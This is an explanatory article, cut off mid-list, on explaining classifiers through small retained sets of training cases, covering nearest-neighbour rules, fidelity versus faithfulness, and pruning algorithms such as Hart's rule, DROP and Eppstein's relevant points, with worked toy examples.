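# Explaining classifiers through small sets of retained training cases

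## What does it mean to explain a classifier by its training cases?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as messages into harmful and harmless. Developers usually build it from training cases, which are past inputs that already have labels. One way to explain what a classifier does is to show a few of those cases. For example, a sender who asks why a filter blocked her message would see two or three earlier messages that moderators had marked as harmful. Another method might give her a formula or a list of suspicious words instead.

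How much she learns depends on how those earlier messages are connected to the classification of hers. The connection is easiest to see in one of the oldest classifiers.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the nearest-neighbour rule in 1951. The rule stores labelled cases and gives each new input the label of the closest one. This version is called 1-NN. The k-NN version takes the majority label among the k closest cases; with two classes, an odd k rules out ties. The stored cases used for comparison are called the reference set. The method is simple, but Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, as the training data grow without limit, the error rate of 1-NN is at most twice the lowest that any classifier could reach.

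Distance needs numbers. Suppose a filter records two counts for each message, the insulting words in it and the times it addresses the reader as "you", and treats the pair as a point on a plane. A new message with two insults and two uses of "you" then lies at these straight-line distances from five stored messages:

| Stored message | Insults | Uses of "you" | Label | Distance from the new message |
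|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | harmful | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 4 | harmless | 2.00 |
| C | 0 | 1 | harmless | 2.24 |
| E | 0 | 0 | harmless | 2.83 |
| D | 5 | 4 | harmful | 3.61 |

1-NN labels the new message harmful because A is closest, while 3-NN labels it harmless because B and C outvote A. Both answers depend only on the reference set, the distance and k, so anyone with the table can redo the decision by hand.

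Counts like these are a poor measure of harm, and recent methods often measure the distance between embeddings instead. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a trained neural network (a model made of layers of adjustable numerical weights) represents an input at a chosen layer. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) ran harmful and benign text through language models and applied k-NN to the embeddings from the second-to-last layer. The choice of representation affects the explanation as well as the label. According to Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, distances between raw inputs tell a user more about the data than about how the model works. With embeddings, however, a person may not see why two cases count as close. If both show something red and round, the viewer may think the colour made them close when the model responded to the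 shape.

### Exemplars and prototypes

An exemplar is a real training case, kept with its label and shown as part of an explanation. Any of the messages A to E could be one. A prototype represents a class but doesn't have to be one of its members. It may be the average of the members, or a list of numbers that a network adjusted during training. The average of the three harmless messages in the table contains two-thirds of an insult, so it can't be a real message, but it still works for classification. A rule that compared the new message with the two class averages would classify it as harmless, whereas 1-NN does not.

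In *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, Zubek and Kuncheva (2018) found no explicit difference between "exemplar" and "prototype" in mathematical fields such as machine learning. They call every member of a reference set a prototype, whether an algorithm selected it from the data or generated it. Generated points may be physically impossible, which does not matter if the only aim is to tell the classes apart, but matters more when a person has to look at them.

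The terms "prototype" and "exemplar" come from a debate among psychologists about how people sort things into categories. Prototype theorists hold that people compare new items with a stored summary of each category, while exemplar theorists hold that people remember the individual members they have met. One argument for exemplars is that a stored average does not record how much a category's members vary. For example, a sphere halfway in size between a basketball and a watermelon is more likely to be a watermelon, because watermelons vary far more in size. Many laboratory results also favoured exemplar models, but Smith and Minda objected in 2000 that more than 30 experiments had used the same artificial set of nine training items, which bears little resemblance to a natural category.

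The dispute between prototype and exemplar theories continues. In the first experiment of *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, a prototype model best fitted the answers of 41 of 71 people, and an exemplar model best fitted those of 14. Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, argue that exemplars which fade from memory can account for data that other researchers had interpreted as a shift towards prototypes. Zubek and Kuncheva hold that, technically, the two theories differ only in how many points represent a category.

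### Three claims and their tests

Placing a few training cases beside a decision does not show how they relate to it. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, found that earlier researchers judged an example's relevance by its closeness in embedding space, by a shared label, or by whether a model trained only on the chosen examples reproduces the original outputs. A blocked sender who reads "because of these three messages" cannot tell which of these criteria the operator has checked, if any. The operator could be claiming that any one of them is met, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

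The decision claim is that the program looks up the shown cases and its output follows from them. Under 3-NN, this is true of A, B and C by construction, provided that the user sees all three. If the rule consults n training cases and the explanation shows m of them, Su and colleagues consider the explanation fully faithful when m equals n. If the operator had shown only message A, the closest, the sender would have seen a harmful message given as the reason for a verdict of "harmless".

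The decision claim can be tested by recomputing the label using only the shown cases, their distances and the stated rule. If the result differs from the classifier's label, the decision depended on something the explanation leaves out. The same is true if two inputs have identical explanations but different labels. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, report examples of this in networks that compare an input with stored parts of training samples. Researchers often describe these networks as interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise treating that description as a claim that needs testing.

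The imitation claim involves a target classifier, which is the trained system whose decisions somebody wants explained, and a surrogate, which is a simpler classifier that imitates it. Suppose a platform filters messages with a large neural network. An auditor takes fifty of the network's training messages, labels them with the network's decisions, and runs 1-NN over them. If this surrogate agrees with the network on nearly every new message, the fifty cases reproduce the network's decisions, although the network does not retrieve them when it classifies a message.

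An auditor can try to refute this by running both models on messages that weren't used to build the surrogate and looking for disagreements. A single disagreement invalidates the explanation of that message, but how many it takes to invalidate the whole surrogate depends on what the auditor wants it for. Some nearest-neighbour models use a network but aren't presented as imitating it. Su and colleagues take only the embeddings from the network and classify with k-NN. They state that k-NN may disagree with the network's own output, so their cases explain the k-NN rule but not the network.

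The training claim is the causal claim that the target classifier gave this output because these cases were in its training data. An ordinary neural network does not use its training cases directly when it labels a message. It uses weights learned from them, and some of the cases may have affected those weights a good deal. The test is to remove the cases, retrain the model and compare the predictions. The change in the prediction is the removal effect of those cases. If removing them does not change the prediction, the claim fails.

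Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that related cases often act as a group, with a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. If the same insult occurs twice in the training data, deleting either copy may change nothing, even though deleting both changes the label. The random seed, which fixes the chance choices made during training, can also significantly alter the result of a removal test, so a tester should know how far the prediction moves when the model is retrained with a different seed and nothing removed. Because repeated retraining takes a lot of computation, researchers usually estimate removal effects instead of measuring them.

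Even in the five-message filter, the decision claim can be true of a case whose presence did not produce the label. A message with five insults and three uses of "you" is closest to D, so 1-NN labels it from D alone. Without D, the closest case would be A, which is also harmful, so the label would stay the same.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

The imitation claim has a natural score. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the target classifier give the same label:

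fidelity = (inputs on which the two labels agree) / (all inputs compared)

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) gives this definition for a finite set of examples, and a second in which fidelity is the probability of agreement on an input drawn from a given distribution. Both figures apply only to the inputs used to compute them, and they can make a poor surrogate look good. If a network blocks 5% of messages, a surrogate that blocks none has 95% fidelity. Fidelity also differs from accuracy. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, treat the target's output as the correct answer, so a good surrogate also copies the target's mistakes.

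Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the classifier reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They want researchers to measure faithfulness on a graded scale, because an explanation simplifies and will be wrong somewhere.

A surrogate can have high fidelity, matching a model's predictions closely, without being faithful to how the model computes them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not explicitly use race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate with a rule about race could match the model's predictions fairly well but misdescribe the computation. *How do I fool you?* (2019) argues that even a surrogate with perfect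 fidelity may hide problems in the target, because correlated features allow it to reach the same outputs using different features.

Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation that matches a classifier's predictions (fidelity) also reflects its reasoning (faithfulness). Rudin's example is a good reason not to accept the assumption.

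*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, notes that many authors nonetheless use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" interchangeably. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity as agreement with the mechanisms behind a prediction and lists faithfulness as another name for it, whereas Guidotti and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean only imitation of the output.

Researchers also disagree about faithfulness itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, which is again close to fidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that, for explanations that point to parts of the input, any two of three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite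 orders. A report of "high faithfulness" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the researchers compared labels or examined how the model produced them.

### One decision or the whole classifier

A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision. A global explanation, as Guidotti and colleagues use the term, lets a person follow the whole logic of a model to all its possible outcomes. For a nearest-neighbour rule, the local explanation is the k cases that determined the decision. The global explanation is the entire reference set, the distance and k, which together fully specify the rule. A reader can take in a reference set of five messages at a glance, but not one of fifty thousand. Rudin puts the number of items that people can handle at once at seven, plus or minus two.

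Su and colleagues describe the trade-offs a designer faces. A rule that consults many cases and shows them all may overwhelm the user. If it shows only a few of them, the explanation is short but incomplete. A rule that consults only a few cases and shows exactly those gives a short and faithful explanation, but may be less accurate. Pruning algorithms make this last design possible by shrinking the reference set itself. If the set becomes small enough, a person can read all of it, and the same few cases explain both each decision and the classifier as a whole.

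## How does leave-one-out pruning decide which cases to keep?

Leave-one-out pruning shrinks a reference set by testing its cases one at a time. The algorithm removes a case, relabels the training data with the remaining cases, and permanently deletes the case if the labels are still good enough. Published algorithms differ in what counts as good enough and in the order in which they test cases. Some related algorithms instead start with very few cases and add more.

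Six cases on a line show how much these choices matter. Class A has cases at 1, 2 and 3, and class B has cases at 7, 8.5 and 10, so A3 is the A case at position 3 and B8.5 is the B case at 8.5. When 1-NN stores all six, its label changes from A to B at 5, halfway between the border cases, A3 and B7. Removing the other four would not move the boundary. The algorithms below keep anywhere from two cases to all six, and when they keep two, the pair is often not A3 and B7.

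### Adding the cases that the current set gets wrong

Peter Hart's condensed nearest neighbour rule of 1968 starts with almost nothing. Angiulli (2007) credits Hart with both the algorithm and the idea behind it, the consistent subset, which is a subset of the training cases from which 1-NN still labels every training case correctly. Wilson and Martinez (2000), in *Reduction Techniques for Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, give these steps:

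1. Pick one case at random from each class and put it in the reference set.
2. Go through the training cases and label each one using only the reference set. Whenever the label is wrong, add that case to the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a whole pass produces no errors.

Every error adds a case to the reference set, so the passes must end, at the latest when the set holds all the training data. The final set is consistent as long as no two identical inputs have different labels, but it may still contain unnecessary cases.

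On the six cases, Hart's rule keeps only the two it drew at random, one A and one B. Any such pair puts the boundary between 4 (from A1 and B7) and 6.5 (from A3 and B10). No training case lies in that range, so the first pass finds no errors and adds nothing. The random draw therefore determines which of the nine possible pairs the rule keeps.

A labelling mistake can make the rule keep more cases. Suppose the training data also contain a case at 8 that was mislabelled A, and that the random draw gives A2 and B8.5. On the first pass, going from left to right, the rule labels the case at 8 as B, because B8.5 is closest. The recorded label is A, so the rule adds A8. On the second pass, B7 is closer to A8 than to B8.5, so the rule labels it A and adds it too. A third pass finds no errors. The final reference set has four cases, including the mislabelled one and B7, which was added only because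 of the mistake.

Wilson and Martinez expect both effects in general. Hart's rule usually keeps noisy cases (those with wrong labels or untypical inputs) because the cases around them have a different label. It then often has to keep good cases nearby as well. A noisy case can also cause more errors after pruning, because the neighbours that limited its region may have been removed. An operator who published such a set as an explanation would be presenting labelling errors as reasons for the classifier's decisions.

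A later algorithm, IB2, makes a single pass through the data, so it can't guarantee a consistent subset. In Wilson and Martinez's tests, IB2 kept 26.6% of the cases and Hart's rule kept 26.7%, with almost the same accuracy, so the repeated passes in Hart's rule made little difference on those data.

### Deleting cases while every label stays correct

G. W. Gates's reduced nearest neighbour rule of 1972 works in the other direction. It starts with all the training cases and takes one out. It then labels the whole training set from the cases that remain, including any that it deleted earlier. If every label is correct, the deletion is permanent. Otherwise the case goes back. Working from left to right through the six cases gives this:

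| Case taken out | Cases that remain | New boundary | Training cases now wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2, A3, B7, B8.5, B10 | 5 | none | delete |
| A2 | A3, B7, B8.5, B10 | 5 | none | delete |
| A3 | B7, B8.5, B10 | none, all inputs are B | A1, A2, A3 | keep |
| B7 | A3, B8.5, B10 | 5.75 | none | delete |
| B8.5 | A3, B10 | 6.5 | none | delete |
| B10 | A3 | none, all inputs are A | B7, B8.5, B10 | keep |

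Testing the cases from left to right leaves A3 and B10, with the boundary at 6.5. The same test run from right to left deletes B10, B8.5, A3 and A2, and leaves A1 and B7, with the boundary at 4. In both orders, the surviving case in each class is the one tested last.

Both sets label all six training cases correctly, but they share no exemplars and disagree on every input between 4 and 6.5. For a new input at 6, the left-to-right classifier chooses A and shows A3 as the reason, while the right-to-left classifier chooses B and shows B7. Storing all six cases also gives B, so left-to-right pruning has changed this decision, and the change can't be detected from the training score.

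Each small set supports the decision claim for its own classifier, because 1-NN looks up A3 in one and B7 in the other. But the only reason A3 is in the set and A1 isn't is that the program read the list from left to right. A different file order would have produced different exemplars and, for some inputs, a different classification.

Choosing all the deletions before making any would remove the dependence on order, but Wilson and Martinez warn that this is dangerous with a rule such as "delete a case if its k nearest neighbours all have its label". With k = 2, all six cases on the line meet this condition, because each has two others of its class nearby, so deleting them together would leave nothing. One-at-a-time deletion avoids this by checking each case against those that remain, which is also why the order matters.

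Gates's rule always produces a subset of Hart's output if deletion starts from that output, but it may not if deletion starts from all the training cases. For example, Hart's rule may finish with A2 and B8.5 when left-to-right deletion from the full set finishes with A3 and B10. Wilson and Martinez state that Gates's rule always produces a subset, although they describe the algorithm as starting from all the training cases.

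Versions of the test also differ in which cases' labels they check, and this affects whether noisy cases are kept. As Wilson and Martinez describe it, Gates's rule allows a deletion if it causes no *other* training case to get a wrong label. The rule can therefore delete A8, the case at 8 that was mislabelled A, because no other case depends on it. If the deleted case must also keep its recorded label, A8 has to stay, since the B cases around it would give it the label B. The Shrink algorithm, which Dennis Kibler and David Aha published in 1987, checks only the deleted case's own label, so it also keeps cases like A8. Wilson and Martinez describe it as sensitive to noise for that reason. On the six clean cases, all three versions of the test give the same results.

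### Leave-one-out error is a different measurement

"Leave one out" also has an older statistical use that is easy to confuse with pruning. To measure a classifier's leave-one-out error, a researcher labels each training case using all the other cases and counts the mistakes. Every case goes back before the next one comes out, and the result is a single score for the whole set. Pruning finds cases the classifier can do without and permanently removes them.

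The two procedures also label stored cases differently. In the deletion test above, a case that is still in the reference set is at distance zero from itself, so 1-NN always labels it correctly. Leave-one-out error removes the case from the reference set before labelling it. *Class Conditional Nearest Neighbor for Large Margin Instance Selection* (Marchiori, 2010) defines training error and leave-one-out error separately for any reference set S.

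In the example on the line, the training error and the leave-one-out error are both zero when all six cases are stored. With only A3 and B10 stored, the training error is still zero, but the leave-one-out error is two out of six. When A3 is left out, only B10 remains to classify it, and when B10 is left out, only A3 remains, so both are misclassified. The pair A1 and B7 has the same two scores. A set with one exemplar per class will always misclassify its own members under leave-one-out, however well it labels other cases.

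A low leave-one-out error for the full set does not guarantee anything about how a pruned set will perform, and a perfect training score after pruning is weak evidence of accuracy on new inputs. Neither number measures how removing a case would affect a neural network. Measuring that requires retraining the network without the case, whereas with a nearest-neighbour rule it is enough to delete the stored case.

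### Deleting the cases that their neighbours contradict

Hart's and Gates's rules try to discard redundant cases, whereas the editing method of Dennis Wilson (not the Wilson of Wilson and Martinez) discards suspicious ones. It deletes a training case if its label differs from the majority label among its k nearest neighbours, where k is usually three. In *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data* (1972), Wilson edited with the three nearest neighbours and then classified new inputs with the single nearest remaining case. He reported that this appears to come quite close to the lowest possible error rate in many problems, even with few labelled cases.

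Editing keeps all six correctly labelled cases. The three nearest neighbours of A3 are A2, A1 and B7, so the majority share its label, and the same is true of the other five. If the mislabelled A8 is present, its three nearest neighbours are B8.5, B7 and B10. None of them shares its label, so editing deletes only A8.

Editing keeps nearly everything because a case deep inside its own class always has the same label as its neighbours. It also deletes some correctly labelled cases near the border, where the classes mix, which smooths the boundary. Editing is useful as a first step before a method that removes more cases, but on its own it leaves too many for anyone to read.

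### DROP: counting the cases that depend on each case

Wilson and Martinez combined deletion and editing in a family of algorithms called DROP (Decremental Reduction Optimization Procedure). DROP is based on the associates of each case. The associates of a case P are the cases that have P among their k nearest neighbours, so P helps to decide their labels. For every stored case, DROP keeps a list of its associates and a list of its k + 1 nearest neighbours. If P is removed, the extra neighbour in each associate's list takes P's place.

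The deletion test for P has three steps:

1. Count the associates of P that their neighbours label correctly while P is among them. Call this number *with*.
2. Replace P by the next nearest neighbour in each associate's list, and count again. Call this number *without*.
3. Delete P if *without* is at least as large as *with*.

Gates's rule rejects any deletion that would cause a misclassification. DROP allows a deletion that causes some errors if it corrects at least as many others among the deleted case's associates. This helps remove noisy cases, because their associates mostly belong to another class and are classified as well or better without them. Wilson and Martinez describe the test as essentially checking whether a deletion would increase the leave-one-out error. DROP therefore combines the two procedures from the previous part by permanently deleting stored cases and judging each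 deletion on predictions in which no case helps classify itself.

**DROP1** applies the test in whatever order the cases come, and counts only associates that are still in the reference set. With k = 1, to keep the arithmetic short, a left-to-right pass first removes A1, because A2 still has A3 beside it. It keeps A2, because without it the nearest neighbour of A3 would be B7, and keeps A3 because A2 needs it for the same reason. It then removes B7, which leaves B8.5 and B10 dependent on each other. The result is A2, A3, B8.5 and B10, with the boundary at 5.75. A right-to-left pass leaves A1, A2, B7 and B8.5, with the boundary at 4.5. The cases survive in pairs because each needs a neighbour of its own class. The two orders still classify points between 4.5 and 5.75 differently, but this is a shorter stretch than before.

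Ignoring the deleted cases causes problems in larger data sets. As a noisy case loses its neighbours, it may acquire associates of its own class from the far side of the original boundary, and the test will then retain it. In the worst case, DROP1 can delete whole clusters, because once most of a cluster has been deleted, the test no longer counts those deleted members.

**DROP2** makes two changes. It keeps deleted cases on the associate lists, so the test covers the whole original training set. Before testing, it also sorts the cases by distance to their nearest enemy, which is the closest case with a different label, and it starts with the case where that distance is largest. On the line, these distances are 7 for B10, 6 for A1, 5.5 for B8.5, 5 for A2, and 4 for both A3 and B7.

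DROP2 first removes B10 and A1. B8.5 then has two associates, B7 and the deleted B10. Without B8.5, the nearest remaining case to B10 would be B7, so B10 would still be classified correctly. But the nearest remaining case to B7 would be A3, so B7 would be misclassified. The number of correctly classified associates would fall from two to one, so DROP2 keeps B8.5. It keeps A2 because A3 would be misclassified without it, and it keeps A3 and B7 for similar reasons. The final set is A2, A3, B7 and B8.5, which puts the boundary back at 5, where it was with all six cases stored.

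Sorting helps even without associates. If Gates's simple test runs through the six cases in the same sorted order, it keeps A3 and B7, the two border cases, and the boundary is again at 5. The result still depends on the order, but that order is now chosen for a purpose, not accidental, so the operator can at least give a reason why these exemplars survived.

**DROP3** runs a noise filter, Wilson's editing, before it sorts and deletes cases. Without the filter, one mislabelled case can distort the sort order, because the correctly labelled cases around it appear to have an enemy close by. With A8 in the data, the distance from B8.5 to its nearest enemy drops from 5.5 to 0.5, and B8.5, which is in the middle of its class, moves behind the true border case B7 in the queue. Wilson's editing prevents this by removing A8. Wilson and Martinez report that in one experiment the filter removed every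 case. Their DROP4 guards against this by filtering out a contradicted case only if its removal does not make the classification of other cases worse.

### Marchiori's scores

Marchiori's class-conditional selection scores every case in advance, then adds cases starting with the highest-scoring. It links each training case to its nearest neighbour in each class, including its own. The links a case receives from its own class count in its favour, because they come from cases it helps to label correctly, while links from other classes count against it.

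For a case a, let w be its share of all the within-class links and b its share of all the between-class links. The score is

score(a) = w · log(2w / (w + b)) − b · log(2b / (w + b))

where a share of zero contributes nothing. Among the six cases, A2 is the nearest A to both A1 and A3, so it receives two of the six within-class links and w is 1/3. No B has A2 as its nearest A, so b is 0. With logarithms to base 2 the score is 1/3, and B8.5 has the same score by the same reasoning. A3 is the nearest A to all three B cases, which makes b equal to 1/2, and its score is about −0.5.

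Marchiori discards every case whose score is zero or negative, because removing a case that receives more links from outside its class than from inside increases the margins of other cases. A case's margin is its distance to the nearest case of another class minus its distance to the nearest case of its own class. Removing A3, for example, makes A2 the nearest A to B7, which increases B7's margin from 2.5 to 3.5.

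The algorithm starts with a core of top-scoring cases, as many as the number of classes or half the number of leave-one-out errors on the full training set, whichever is larger. It then adds the next case on the list for as long as the training error keeps falling, and stops once that error is down to the leave-one-out error of the full set. On the line, the core is A2 and B8.5, which put the boundary at 5.25. They already label every case correctly, so the algorithm adds no more. Both exemplars come from the middle of their classes, whereas DROP2 would also have kept cases from the edge.

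A second phase thins the set by keeping the cases that help define the boundary between classes. It first keeps every selected case that is the nearest of its class to some selected case of another class, then repeats this on the remaining selected cases until the training error rises. Marchiori reports that, on her data, the first phase kept about 40% of the training cases and the second took 3.5 rounds on average.

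She compared the methods on 3 artificial and 19 real data sets. The two phases together were about as accurate as DROP3, and the difference in storage was not significant. The first phase alone was significantly more accurate than either, but kept more cases. She also found that removing a small fraction of the data hardly changed the selection. This stability is valuable in an explanation, and it comes partly from the scoring, because the scores don't depend on the order in which a program reads the data, apart from ties.

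### Running costs

Gates's rule is very slow to run if every training case is relabelled from scratch for each possible deletion. Labelling 10,000 training cases by comparing them with up to 10,000 stored ones takes up to 100 million distance calculations, so testing 10,000 deletions would take up to a trillion. Practical algorithms avoid this repetition.

Hart's rule is faster because the reference set is small for most of the run. Wilson and Martinez say that the time is proportional to n × s for methods that build up a set and to n² for methods that need all the distances, where n is the number of training cases and s is the number kept. DROP calculates its neighbour lists once. After that, each deletion test takes time proportional to k alone, and only an actual deletion requires another search through the data. The time for Marchiori's selection also grows with n² in the worst case.

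One way to avoid order dependence is to test every possible deletion in each round and carry out only the best. García, Derrac and colleagues (2012), in *Prototype Selection for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, left a method of this kind out of their comparison because it could not run on more than 500 cases. García and colleagues' technical report of the same title describes it under the name Backward Sequential Edition. The method stops when no deletion improves the classifier's performance, so it would delete none of the six cases, on which performance is perfect from the start.

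García and colleagues also considered some of the methods they ran, including Gates's rule, potentially too slow for data sets of up to 20,000 cases. For still larger data, they divided the training set into blocks of about 10,000 cases, pruned each block separately and pooled the survivors. This makes slow methods usable, but no test has checked the pooled set as a whole. Even if the survivors from a case's own block label it correctly, a survivor from another block with a different label may lie closer to it. A method that guarantees a consistent subset of each block therefore can't guarantee that the pooled set is consistent.

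Pruning takes extra computation once, and it makes every later classification faster. On the seven large data sets in that study, every pruned classifier labelled cases at least three times as fast as plain 1-NN, and the fastest was nearly 100 times as fast.

### How many cases remain

Wilson and Martinez measured storage and accuracy on 31 classification tasks from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. They split each data set into ten parts, pruned nine of them, and used the cases that remained to classify the tenth, repeating this until each part had been the test set once. All methods used k = 3 and the same distance measure, which handles both numbers and categories. They did not run Gates's rule because they considered DROP2 an improvement on it.

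The comparison includes Explore, a method R. M. Cameron-Jones published in 1995. Explore gives each candidate set a penalty that rises with the number of cases it stores and the number of training cases it misclassifies. After building a first set, Explore makes 1,000 random attempts to improve it by adding, removing or swapping a case. The table gives the averages over the 31 tasks. The last three columns convert the average share into a number of cases for training sets of three sizes.

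| Method | Accuracy (%) | Cases kept (%) | Kept of 200 | Kept of 1,000 | Kept of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 82.11 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Wilson's editing | 80.95 | 83.34 | 167 | 833 | 41,670 |
| Hart's rule | 76.48 | 26.69 | 53 | 267 | 13,345 |
| DROP1 | 72.65 | 8.41 | 17 | 84 | 4,205 |
| DROP2 | 81.07 | 14.03 | 28 | 140 | 7,015 |
| DROP3 | 81.14 | 14.31 | 29 | 143 | 7,155 |
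| Explore | 79.24 | 2.01 | 4 | 20 | 1,005 |

DROP3 kept about one-seventh of the original cases and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. It was significantly more accurate than Hart's rule and kept about half as many cases. DROP2 uses nearly the same test as DROP1, but it also keeps track of the deleted cases and sorts the queue. These two changes raised accuracy by more than eight points, though DROP2 kept 56 more cases in every 1,000.

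The experimenters then mislabelled 10% of the training cases, left the test labels correct, and reran the experiment. Hart's rule now kept 38.3% of the cases, up from 26.7%, and its accuracy fell to 68.1%. If the rule kept most of the mislabelled cases, as its design suggests, about a quarter of its exemplars had wrong labels. DROP3 kept fewer cases than before, 11.5%, and its accuracy of 80.0% was slightly higher than the unpruned classifier's 78.9%. When labels are unreliable, filtering cases before pruning improves both the classifier and the exemplars that people will see.

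García and colleagues ran a larger comparison, of 42 methods on 58 data sets. Of these sets, 39 have at most 2,000 cases and the other 19 have at most 20,000. The researchers also tested on held-out tenths, but they classified with 1-NN and straight-line distance, and they averaged three runs of any method that involves chance. Some methods, like Hart's and Gates's, keep border cases and discard interior ones, and none of these was more accurate than 1-NN with all the cases. Editing could improve accuracy but removed few cases. Most of the methods that combined high accuracy with small sets were slow searches that, like Explore, try many changes to a whole candidate set.

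The earlier study omitted Gates's rule, but García and colleagues list it among the five best methods overall for the trade-off between size and accuracy. They measure that trade-off by multiplying accuracy by the share of cases removed, which heavily favors small sets. By the same formula, the averages in the table give Explore 0.78 and DROP3 0.70, although DROP3 is about two points more accurate. An operator who wants a readable set may well accept the lower accuracy, but one who mainly wants correct decisions should compare accuracy and the share of cases removed separately.

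A reader can handle at most nine items at once, taking the top of Rudin's range. DROP3 would keep that few only if the training data had no more than about 60 cases. For Explore, at its average rate, the limit is about 450 training cases. These figures are rough because the share kept varies between data sets. For a modest content filter with 50,000 messages, even Explore's average rate would leave about 1,000 exemplars, far too many to read as a whole.

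How easy a retained set is to read depends on the kind of cases in it as well as their number. García and colleagues plotted the cases that several methods kept from banana, an artificial set of 5,300 points on a plane. The smallest selection, from a search method called SSMA, removed about 98% of the cases, leaving roughly 100, and was more accurate than unpruned 1-NN. A person can see at a glance where 100 points lie on a plane and which regions they divide, but 100 messages would take much longer to read and would not show the boundary between the classes.

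Percentages are a poor guide to how far pruning could go in a particular problem, because the size of a consistent subset depends on how intricate the boundary between the classes is and how many labels are wrong. If the line held 1,000 A cases between 1 and 3 and 1,000 B cases between 7 and 10, any one A and any one B would still label all 2,000 correctly, and pruning would keep 0.1% of them. There are a million such pairs, and a deletion test that checks only for correct labels gives no reason to prefer one over another.

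## Which cases should a small set contain?

If a million pairs of cases all label the training data correctly, a designer needs a more definite aim to justify choosing one pair. Researchers have pursued three aims. Some look for the fewest cases that still label all the training data correctly. Others require the smaller set to give every possible input the same label as the full set. Statisticians who want to understand their data look for cases that represent each class. These aims lead to different choices even for the six cases on a line from the previous section (A1, A2, A3, B7, B8.5 and B10). Keeping the label of every possible input the same leads to A3 and B7, while representing each class can lead to A2 and B8.5.

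### The smallest consistent subset

The first aim leads to a minimum consistent subset, which is a consistent subset with as few cases as possible. On the line, any pair of one A and one B is a minimum consistent subset, so minimising the size gives no reason to prefer A3 and B7 to A1 and B10.

Rohrer and Weber (2023) point out in *Reducing Nearest Neighbor Training Sets Optimally and Exactly* that finding a minimum consistent subset is NP-hard with two or more classes. No known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only as a power of the number of cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Flores-Velazco (2020) reports in *Social Distancing is Good for Points too!* that even finding a consistent subset within a certain factor of the minimum size is NP-hard. That factor grows with the number of dimensions and as the classes get closer together.

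Practical programs therefore use heuristics such as Hart's rule, and theorists ask how large the resulting sets can get. The answers depend on two properties of the data. The first, κ, is the number of cases that are the nearest enemy of at least one other case. On the line, B7 is the nearest enemy of all three A cases and A3 of all three B cases, so κ is 2. The second, γ, is the smallest distance between cases of different classes divided by the largest distance between any two cases. Here γ is 4/9. One labelling mistake can change both properties. Including the mislabelled A8 raises κ to 3 and lowers γ to 1/18.

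The NET algorithm keeps cases that are at least γ apart, and enough of them that every training case is closer than γ to one it has kept. Two cases that close must have the same label, so the result is always consistent. NET is guaranteed to keep at most ⌈1/γ⌉^(D+1) cases, where D is a measure of dimension that equals 1 on a line and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the six cases the limit is nine, but a left-to-right run would keep only A1 and B7. With A8 included, no two cases are closer than γ, so NET would keep all seven. Flores-Velazco notes that simple heuristics often run faster than NET on real data and keep fewer cases.

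Angiulli's FCNN (fast condensed nearest neighbour) is the most popular of these heuristics. It starts with the case closest to the centre of each class. Each pass then adds, for every kept case, one of the cases it mislabels, usually the closest. On the line, FCNN starts with A2 and B8.5, finds no errors and stops. Its weakness is that a single pass can add cases that lie very close together, each for a different kept case. Flores-Velazco built a three-dimensional training set with 11 classes in which this happens repeatedly, and showed that the number of cases FCNN keeps can exceed κ by any factor.

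His remedy, SFCNN, adds only one case per pass, so the number it keeps is at most proportional to κ · log(1/γ) · 4^(D+1). The bound for another heuristic, RSS, depends only on κ and the dimension, and a third, MSS, has no bound in terms of κ. Such guarantees limit how many exemplars a person has to read, but they don't determine which cases those will be, and they cover only the labels of the training cases.

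*Coresets for the Nearest-Neighbor Rule* (Flores-Velazco and Mount, 2020) extended the guarantee to new inputs by defining subsets that give approximately the right result for any input. Other researchers require an exact match.

### Keeping every decision unchanged

Eppstein (2021), in *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification*, calls a training case relevant if removing it would change the 1-NN label of at least one possible input. Other papers call these cases "border points". Of the six cases, only A3 and B7 are relevant. Removing A3 would move the boundary from 5 to 4.5, and removing B7 would move it from 5 to 5.75.

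Eppstein proves that removing all the irrelevant cases together also leaves every decision unchanged, so A3 and B7 alone put the boundary back at 5. The proof divides the space into one cell per stored case, made up of the inputs closer to that case than to any other stored case. The decision boundary consists of the walls between neighbouring cells with different labels, and the cases on both sides of such a wall are relevant.

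The relevant cases alone give every input its original label, because the label doesn't change along the straight line from an input to its nearest relevant case. If it did, the line would cross a wall between two relevant cases, and at least one of them would be closer to the input than the nearest relevant case, which is impossible.

Eppstein's algorithm finds the relevant cases without working out all the cells:

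1. Join all the training cases into a tree of straight links with the smallest possible total length. Wherever a link joins two classes, mark the cases at both ends as relevant.
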